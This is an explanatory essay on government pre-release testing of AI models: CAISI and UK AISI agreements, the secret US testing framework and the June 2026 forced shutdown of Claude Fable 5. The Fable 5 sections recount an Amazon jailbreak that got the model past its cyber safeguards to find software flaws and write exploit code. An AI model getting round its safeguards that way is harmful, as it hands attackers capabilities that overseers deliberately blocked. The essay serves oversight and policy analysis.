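# How government testing of AI models before release could produce clear and binding decisions

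## What a government test can end in, and what makes the result binding

In pre-deployment testing, a government body evaluates an AI model before the developer releases it. The main US tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI succeeded the US AI Safety Institute in 2025 and became CAISSI in autumn 2026, though most records of its testing use the older initials. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the UK government launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Developers give both bodies early access by agreement.

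By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But the tests have not produced a decision that a developer, another agency or the public can read and rely on. This mattered in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline three days after launch, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about what they had settled in earlier contacts. Whether testing could produce a firmer result depends on what officials can tell a developer when a test ends and who has to respect that answer.

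### Models, safeguards and early access

A model is a trained AI system that turns an input, such as a typed request, into an output. It consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Before offering a model to users, a developer normally adds safeguards, which are measures that stop it from giving dangerous help. Some are built in by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others run alongside the model, such as classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. A jailbreak is a way of getting past safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, while a narrow one unlocks only a specific behaviour, so an official learns little from hearing only that someone has found "a jailbreak".

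A developer can release a model in stages, first to a few trusted partners, then to the public through its own servers, and finally by publishing the weights for anyone to download. While the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can still repair a safeguard or shut the model down, but nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. British and American testers at UK AISI and CAISI examined the model together for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

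*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes how its testers work. They ask a model large sets of questions and have another AI system grade the answers. They also give the model software tools and set it tasks, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer. Specialists probe the model by hand, which is known as red-teaming. Other studies compare people using the model with people using ordinary tools such as web search. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a report. Full red-teaming and human studies can take several weeks.

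Much of this testing measures what a model could do for someone who had already bypassed its safeguards. For this reason, developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST explained. Attacking the safeguards is a separate exercise, and a result from one kind of test is weak evidence about the other.

Access also depends on the goodwill of both the developer and its home government. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, October 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release, but had since dropped the request.

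### Five answers to one test

Officials who have finished a test can stay silent, report their findings, give an opinion, promise not to act, or authorise the release. An invented case shows how much these outcomes differ. A company, Larkfield, gives a government agency early access to its model, Heron. With the safeguards off, Heron completes 22 of 40 exercises in breaking into computer networks, compared with 17 for the best model already on sale. With the safeguards on, the testers find two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. From here on, only the agency's response to these results changes.

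Suppose the agency sends nothing. Larkfield's managers may take this as consent, while the agency's staff think they have not formed a view. Both readings are reasonable. A legislature can give official silence a meaning, as Congress did for large mergers. The merging companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, normally for 30 days. If the agencies do not act in that time, the companies may close the deal. The agencies may also end the wait early, and must then publish a notice that neither intends to act within the waiting period. Under the merger-notification section of the U.S. Code (2017), however, the agencies' failure to act does not bar a proceeding against the deal at any later time. Larkfield, by contrast, has no deadline after which the agency's silence would let it proceed.

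A report of findings would at least give Larkfield the numbers. The joint American and British report on OpenAI's o1 model is a good example. The testers ran trial versions of their tasks, adjusted prompts and tools where the model failed for technical reasons, ran the full set, fixed the remaining faults and ran it again. On 40 public hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each, o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as an indication that the system was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested a version without all the protections planned for the public one, and they expected users to discover techniques the testers had not had time to find.

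A findings report would give Larkfield Heron's score of 22 but leave open whether 22 is too many. To settle that, someone must set a threshold, preferably before the test. UK AISI said in 2024 that one of its long-term aims was to define in advance which results would count as crossing a line. It has otherwise kept to findings on principle. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the British technology department (DSIT), ruled out labelling systems "safe" or taking responsibility for release decisions. The AI Safety Institute (2024) added that it gave no warranty that its feedback was accurate. In October 2026, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute was still not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

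An opinion supplies the missing judgement. The agency might write that, in its view, Heron with its launch safeguards does not make serious cyberattacks materially easier. How far Larkfield can rely on that opinion depends on its form. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an unusually clear rule about this, *Advisory opinions*, published in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. An opinion that the FDA issues in writing under the rule is its formal position, and the agency must follow it until it amends or revokes it. The same view from an FDA employee on the telephone, or in a letter outside the procedure, is only that employee's best judgement at the time and does not commit the agency. The rule would not fit Heron neatly, because it covers matters of general applicability, and the FDA may refuse a request that concerns one particular product and raises no broad policy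 issue. But the agency testing Heron could still make sure everyone knows beforehand which documents are binding.

In a promise not to act, the agency says it will not try to stop the release if the facts are as Larkfield described them. The best-known form is the no-action letter, in which agency staff say they would not recommend enforcement on the facts described. Such a promise need not imply approval. Officials might find Heron worrying but decide that restricting it would achieve nothing because a rival model is nearly as capable. They might also think well of Heron and still promise nothing. The FDA's rule ties the agency's opinion to a promise not to act, because the Commissioner may not recommend legal action against someone who acted in line with an opinion still in force.

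Finally, the agency could authorise the release. An authorisation changes Larkfield's legal position only if releasing Heron without one would be unlawful. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary testing framework and specified that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Under such a framework, Larkfield could release Heron without a letter "authorising" it. The letter might impress customers, but it would have almost no legal effect unless it also contained an opinion or a promise.

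### Binding on whom?

A statement is binding when it limits what a named body may later do. One letter can bind one body and leave five others free, yet people often call a decision "binding" without saying whom it binds.

If staff signed the promise not to act on Heron, it commits them to a recommendation, and their superiors may decide otherwise. If the promise binds the agency itself, as advisory opinions bind the FDA, the agency can usually still withdraw or override it. The FDA can revoke an opinion at any time. It can also act against a standing opinion when there is an immediate and significant danger to health, though only the Commissioner can approve this and may not delegate the decision. After revoking an opinion, the FDA continues to accept what people did in reliance on it, unless the Commissioner finds that substantial public interest considerations rule that out.

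Other agencies are a harder problem for Larkfield, because a promise from one does not restrain the rest. The June 2026 order gives roles in frontier-model testing to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, with Commerce among those they consult, and it leaves every department's existing legal authority intact. A court might not hold the government to a promise either. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so Larkfield could not sue on the order itself if officials changed their minds. Even the FDA's formal opinions serve in court only as illustrations of acceptable and unacceptable practice, not as legal requirements.

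If a hospital loses its records to an attacker using Heron, an agency's promise about its own behaviour does not remove any claim the law gives the hospital against Larkfield. Only another law could do that. The developer may also take on new duties in return for the government's restraint. For example, an agency might make its promise conditional on Larkfield keeping the launch safeguards in place and reporting any universal jailbreak within a day.

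### Choosing to ask, and being held to the answer

Testing is voluntary today, but its results could still be binding, because whether a company has to apply for a test is separate from whether it has to follow the result.

American administrative law already has a procedure that companies can enter voluntarily and that ends in a binding result. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency may issue a declaratory order "to terminate a controversy or remove uncertainty". Usually a company petitions for one, and the agency may decline. An order imposes no penalty, but it legally binds both the agency and the named party on the facts it assumes. The company can ask a court to review the order, and the agency can change its position only in a new proceeding and with an adequate explanation. *Declaratory Orders* (2015), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United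 States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, argues for using these orders because informal guidance, though usually reliable, can be reversed after a deal is complete. The damage can then be severe, and as the stakes rise, even a small chance of reversal becomes intolerable.

A frontier model launch fits that description well, but there are two obstacles to using declaratory orders for it. First, a declaratory order settles how *existing* legal requirements apply, and CAISI has no licensing rule to interpret. Its remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* consists of voluntary agreements, unclassified evaluations, guidelines and work on standards. Some body with legal power over AI releases would have to issue the order, or Congress would have to supply a rule. Second, ACUS found that agencies were persistently reluctant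 to issue such orders even where they plainly could. Still, the president's refusal to authorise compulsory preclearance leaves open whether an answer to a voluntary request could bind the agency that gives it.

### Four questions for a reader

A binding decision can be useless to outsiders if they cannot tell what it covers. A determination is a written official conclusion about a stated model, for a stated use, based on stated evidence. It is legible when an outsider can tell what the officials decided, about which system, on what evidence, and until when.

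The o1 report documents its evidence well, giving task counts, attempts and margins of error. It is also admirably frank that the testers decided nothing about release. It is less clear about which system they tested. The testers call it a pre-deployment version in one place and a version released on December 5, 2024 in another, and they add that it lacked the public version's full protections. A specialist can probably reconcile these descriptions, but a judge or a hospital's security officer might not be able to. CAISI was clearer about sources in its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, where it separated its own tests from the developer's self-reported results.

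Testers have had least reason to answer the question "until when", because a finding describes a single moment and needs no expiry date. A determination needs either an expiry date or a list of events that end it. The AI Security Institute has in effect drafted such a list by naming changes that might call for a new test: a significant model update, a new tool such as web search, further training for a special field, a longer memory for text, or an outside discovery of a way around the safeguards. The developer can't control the last of these. Heron could remain unchanged from the day of the letter and still become more dangerous if an outsider published a way around its safeguards.

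### What each side wants from the answer

Developers want to know whether officials could order a product off the market, ideally before they have told customers a launch date. They have other reasons for volunteering for tests; Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* mentions building public trust and confidence. But trust is a poor substitute for certainty about what officials can do, and a company that has handed over its model and answered every question has a fair claim to a clear answer.

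Officials want room to react, and they have good scientific reasons. In 2024 the British testers considered their field too young to certify any system as safe, and called it an open question how fully any test can reveal what a model can do. An agency that promised never to revisit Heron would have to ignore any new evidence. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that companies' commercial incentives create pressure to rush anything that must happen before release. She would rather see regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, of the most capable models inside each company. If she is right, a determination with a fixed term and a renewal date would suit the risk better than one tied to launch day.

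The public takes no part in these exchanges but wants to know the grounds for the result, and so far it has been told little. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 without releasing it. The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some secrecy has a legitimate purpose. The AI Safety Institute kept its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and a full account of how Heron broke into a network would show others how to do it. These are reasons to withhold the exercises and the jailbreaks, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold the conclusion, the name of the version tested, or the date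 the result expires.

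## The US testing agreements and the unpublished framework

An American developer can show the government an unreleased model under a standing agreement with CAISI or through the voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Under the framework, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered". Most of the documents from both channels pass privately between officials and the developer.

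### Testing by agreement

The first agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding, which usually records what the parties intend to do without creating legally enforceable duties. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up access to major new models before and after public release, along with joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute also planned to suggest possible safety improvements to the two companies, in close collaboration with UK AISI. A test would therefore end in advice to the developer, and NIST did not mention a deadline for that advice or any decision that would follow it.

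NIST had presented the agreements as building on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the agreements continued. By May 2026 the parties had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST announced this together with new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but did not say which of the old terms had changed. A spokesperson said only that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing" under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) had reported fourteen months earlier that xAI had already signed an agreement with the institute. Outsiders can therefore learn that at least five large developers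 have agreements, but not what each has promised.

NIST's May announcement gives the fullest official account of how testing works under these agreements. CAISI is the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Tests can take place in a classified environment, and evaluators from other agencies may join them. These evaluators give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government that CAISI convenes. NIST lists three purposes for the agreements: sharing information, prompting voluntary product improvements, and giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of the international competition.

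None of these purposes requires anyone to reach a conclusion about a release. If Larkfield, the invented developer from the previous section, submitted its model Heron, it could expect comments, possibly from several agencies. But NIST's description does not entitle it to be told whether those agencies were satisfied. An agency whose staff had joined the test could object to the release months later, and Larkfield might have no record of what that agency had seen or thought at the time.

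The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the original agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI could choose to publish a report, and sometimes did.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The day before NIST's announcement in May, news reports suggested that the administration was considering clearance of new models before release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, did not require such clearance. Its third section gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a secret way of measuring how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework with developers.

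Officials use classified benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, to assess a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold. A model above the threshold is a *covered frontier model*. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Only cyber capability counts, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not be covered. The order gives no number or definition for the threshold, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out to Congress.

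This designation is the first official conclusion the process produces about a particular model. The White House text says officials will share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not require the NSA to put a designation in writing, give reasons, or identify the version it tested.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before a planned release to "other trusted partners". Officials and the developer choose those partners together. These organisations get the model early, partly to use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.

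The 30-day period is a maximum, and it runs until the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. Its end has no legal effect. Suppose Larkfield hands over Heron on September 1 and wants the first hospitals to have it on October 1. By then, officials may be satisfied, worried or still testing. The order does not provide for a document in any of these cases. It also does not treat silence as consent, unlike merger law, which does so when a waiting period ends. The order is much more specific about protecting Larkfield's secrets, and makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure.

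Larkfield could also ignore the framework, since it is voluntary. But the order's clause against mandatory licensing limits only what officials may build from that section of the order. They can still use their powers under other laws, even against a developer that completes the 30 days. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider the voluntary framework alongside the administration's other approaches, such as requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model. It also said a voluntary review could miss something if major developers stay out, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short.

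The order also left CAISI's role unclear. In May, NIST had described CAISI as the industry's main contact, but the order, issued four weeks later, did not mention it. The NSA decides which models are covered, and Commerce has only a consulting role, through NIST's director. The order does not specify how the results of a CAISI test would reach the NSA, or whether the NSA would have to consider them.

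### Seven pages and 28 messages

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also would not say who had seen the framework. Developers outside the talks therefore could not prepare for the terms or find out whether their competitors had already accepted them.

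The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued on September 1. It wanted information about the framework, its legal authority and the companies taking part, according to the organisation's page on the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). A week after the lawsuit, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

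The government's first response ran to 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly everything. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in it beyond the fact that two senior White House technology officials were involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of record, and The Information reported that the two sides had reached an agreement in September. But on October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found.

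The refusal came with an index describing each record, which is the best public description so far of the paperwork behind the framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised the index.

| Withheld record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
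| Draft of an executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The 28 messages, all emails except for one letter from the Commerce Department, are the most revealing. They name the trusted partners that the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The process therefore does produce written, case-by-case answers, but these only approve customers. If a message allowed a certain bank early access to Heron, Larkfield still would not know whether officials were content for everyone else to have it.

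Officials sent the first message five weeks before the date on the framework, so they were clearing partners before they had finished writing the rules. If they were clearing partners for a "covered model", someone had presumably decided that the model was covered. The index lists no record of such a decision, but Protect Democracy had not asked for one in its narrowed request.

### The arguments over secrecy

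The government cited four of the Act's exemptions to withhold the records. Exemption 1 protects national security, and the government warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage". Exemption 3 covers information that another statute shields, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. The government invoked it because the lists of trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that had gone to the National Cyber Director's office for national security purposes. Exemption 5 covers presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice.

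These are good reasons to keep some of the material unpublished. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. A public list of the companies with early access to a powerful hacking model would show thieves where to look for it. Customer lists also have commercial value, and developers might stop volunteering if the government published theirs.

The case for secrecy is weaker for the procedure itself, meaning how a developer applies, who signs the answer, and what the answer commits the government to. It is hard to see how publishing these would help an attacker, and the order had already made the outline public. Yet the government maintained that it could not release any part of the seven pages separately. Its claim to protect internal deliberation also fits a finished framework poorly, because that privilege generally covers advice given before a decision.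 The national security ground therefore probably matters more. The only record the government identified on legal authority was a draft order written nine days before Trump signed the final one. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds as of early November.

Critics of the secrecy can still support testing. Allen wants rigorous testing of frontier models, but objects that the executive branch is "choosing which companies can release their products" and which customers get access to them. The 28 messages support the claim about customers. The claim about releases goes further than the public record, because the order disclaims any licensing power and no public document shows officials using the framework to veto a launch. Still, a company that had watched the government force a competitor's model offline in June might hesitate to decline a voluntary review, which would explain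 the phrase "secret de facto regulatory regime" in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that keeping the terms and criteria among a few powerful people invites corruption, as well as mistakes that more openness could prevent. Both are plausible, though there is no public evidence that either has happened. A developer that gets harsher terms than a rival can't complain about the difference if it never sees the rival's terms. And outside researchers can't point out a badly chosen test without knowing roughly what it measures.

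### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI's own reports might have made up for some of this secrecy, but they stopped too. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the June order. A short pause would have been defensible, because the government was still deciding which cyber results to classify and CAISI could have published something that the NSA would soon treat as secret. But the framework was complete by August, and CAISI had still not resumed publishing in early November, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Congress had been asking for an explanation since August.

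CAISI was in a weak position to resist. A director appointed in April 2026 lost the job within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Its responsibilities, including the testing agreements, have no basis in statute, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so the administration can change them without congressional approval.

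Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The evidence is thin, since both officials spoke anonymously after leaving government, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. Some critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money.

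If the account is right, the informality is itself a problem. Many government testers report to political appointees, but a written reporting line would at least show who could change a result. With an informal one, developers could not be sure that the White House agreed with a favourable finding, and readers could not rule out that the White House had asked for an unfavourable one.

### What the British and joint reports disclose

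Outsiders have had to rely heavily on reports from UK AISI, some written jointly with the American testers, to learn what governments found in frontier models. The 2024 report on OpenAI's o1 shows that such a report can include details like task counts and success rates without revealing anything dangerous. A specialist could dispute its methods, which nobody can do with the NSA's benchmarks.

The testers' warning that their results did not show o1 to be safe has a scientific basis. A score shows that a model can do at least that well with the testers' tools and in the time they had. Someone with better tools or more time might get better results from the same model, so a low score can't prove that the model is harmless.

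UK AISI's disclaimers also keep responsibility with the developer. A company that launched a model because of a favorable report from the institute would find it hard to argue later that the British government had approved it.

The two institutes could still publish together in July 2026, when they issued their joint assessment of Kimi K3. But Kimi K3 was a Chinese model already on the market, so the assessment is weak evidence of how openly either government would now report on an unreleased American model.

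The Trump administration reportedly asked developers to withhold those American models from UK AISI before release, which left British access in doubt until the administration dropped the request. If the request had stood while CAISI was publishing nothing, the public could have lost its main source of government findings on American models at launch. Developers can now share models with British testers again, but they are not required to.

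## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: two releases without a settled record

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order on voluntary testing and almost two months before the White House finished the framework. There was therefore no official procedure for Anthropic to follow or standard way for officials to object. OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 during the same period. Both companies had been in contact with officials for weeks, but the public still can't tell what they settled.

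### From launch to shutdown

In April, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of companies under Project Glasswing. Mythos could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so Anthropic wanted these companies to fix their systems before anyone else had such a tool. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the company later gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations that would also get access, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The Washington Post, which Herrera and Nolan cite, reported that this damaged trust and that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

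On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity and most requests about biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In its launch post, Anthropic said that outsiders working for rewards had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. It also said that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

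Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable 5. Within two days its researchers found a way to make the model do security work that its safeguards normally blocked, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, Herrera and Nolan report. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

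The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of June 12. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said it got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Later, on Trump's instructions, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to warn him that a letter was coming. After reading it, Amodei realised that the models would have to go offline and called back. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*.

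The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and imposed export controls, which normally restrict sending goods or technology abroad. US rules also count giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national without a Commerce licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

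Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said this kind of letter did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. Only about a day passed between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter, which is too short for a full evaluation. Officials had probably either made a quick check of Amazon's finding or relied on concerns they already had about the model.

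### Notified, tested, approved

The published accounts of what happened before June 9 use several verbs, and each verb makes a different claim.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government multiple times about the planned release, and that the government did not object. The notices show only that someone in the government knew the date. The lack of an objection means little unless the official who stayed silent had the authority to object and knew that Anthropic would treat silence as an answer. Axios did not report which officials received the notices.

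Anthropic made a stronger claim in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown. It said it had worked with the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams to red-team Fable's safeguards "for thousands of hours in total". By this account the government was among the testers, but American officials could have contributed very few of those hours. Anthropic did not separately report what those officials had concluded. On June 30 it added that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards, but it did not say whether they had tested the old ones before the launch or only during the shutdown.

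Neither Anthropic nor the officials have said that the government approved Fable 5 before launch or gave an assurance that it would leave the model on the market. The administration had approved a list of customers for Mythos. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick posted on June 30 that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Readers could easily mistake these events for a pre-launch approval of Fable 5.

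Some secondary reports make the opposite error. TechSpot wrote that Fable 5 launched with "no pre-brief", which contradicts Anthropic's account of joint testing. It is also hard to reconcile with the administration's account that officials had discussed the release with Anthropic beforehand.

### The administration's case

Multiple sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the June 2 order. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also quotes a senior official who blamed the controls on the company's response to the bypass. In this account, Anthropic did not take the request for a fix seriously enough, given the expectations officials had set before the launch. A source familiar with the government's thinking similarly told Axios that "this would have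 never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". His account is second-hand. In the full statement, which the blog thezvi reproduced, he presented it as what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside the government. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details, only the demand to withdraw the model. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was reachable. The official said Anthropic had claimed he was at a wellness retreat. The company's source denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

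On the substance, the administration had a reasonable case for a pause. Anthropic had warned that models of this class posed significant risks, and had justified the public release by citing the strength of its safeguards. When several companies reported that those safeguards had failed, officials had good reason to want access suspended while they checked the reports. A few days offline would have done far less harm than a serious attack on a bank or hospital.

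The "first test case" argument is weaker because the order did not require clearance and its framework was unfinished. Officials may have told Anthropic privately what they expected, but they have not published any such expectations, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic broke a clear understanding or failed to guess what officials wanted.

### How serious was the bypass?

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same work on other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos. But administration officials told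 Fox Business that the bypass had opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she described the work in the report as ordinary defence, and argued that nobody could remove the model's ability to do it without making the model worse at repairing code. She and dozens of other security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter named GPT-5.5, Kimi 2.7 and several Claude models as able to reproduce the findings, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. If so,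 the other signatories, though well qualified to judge what such models can do, were relying on descriptions of it.

The disagreement arose partly because Anthropic and its defenders looked at what had got through the safeguards, while officials seem to have worried more about the capabilities behind them. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, a jailbreak that yields only harmless output from a very capable model is still alarming, because the next one may release something worse. UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak made that worry credible. But Anthropic had said at launch that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak, and it argued that recalling models over narrow ones would halt new releases across the industry. No agreed scale of jailbreak severity existed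 to settle the matter, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon and other companies only afterwards.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already resolved the problem. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA told the company its changes weren't good enough. Anthropic then made more changes, resulting in a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Outsiders can infer little from that figure about how the classifier handles other techniques. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same flaws. If the company's tests were right, the fix may have denied attackers very little. The classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, which inconvenienced ordinary programmers.

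Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers "agree" that both the old and the new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Readers have only the company's word for this, because CAISI had reportedly paused its public reports. Anthropic's claim may not conflict with the official's account, since safeguards can be very strong and still fall short of what an agency wants. But if CAISI thought highly of the old safeguards, it is less clear what evaluation Kessler meant when he cited CAISI to defend the shutdown.

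### What the Commerce letters decided

Lutnick eased the controls in two steps, and his letters are the firmest official conclusions in the case.

| Letter | Decision | Who could have access | Power to revisit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Anthropic needs a licence to give either model to foreign nationals | In law, US nationals; in practice, nobody | Applies "until further notice" |
| June 26 | No licence needed for Mythos 5 within an approved group | Listed organisations and their foreign staff, and Anthropic's foreign staff | Lutnick may change the list at any time, or the controls if circumstances change |
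| June 30 | Controls withdrawn for both models | Anyone Anthropic chooses to serve | Commerce may reimpose controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments |

In his letter of June 26, Lutnick allowed the release of the more dangerous version, Mythos 5, first because officials could control who used it. He wrote that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to have the model. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). In return, Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", a phrase that Lutnick did not explain, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted. He called Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the "Covered Models", a term easily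 confused with the "covered frontier models" that the NSA designates under the June 2 order.

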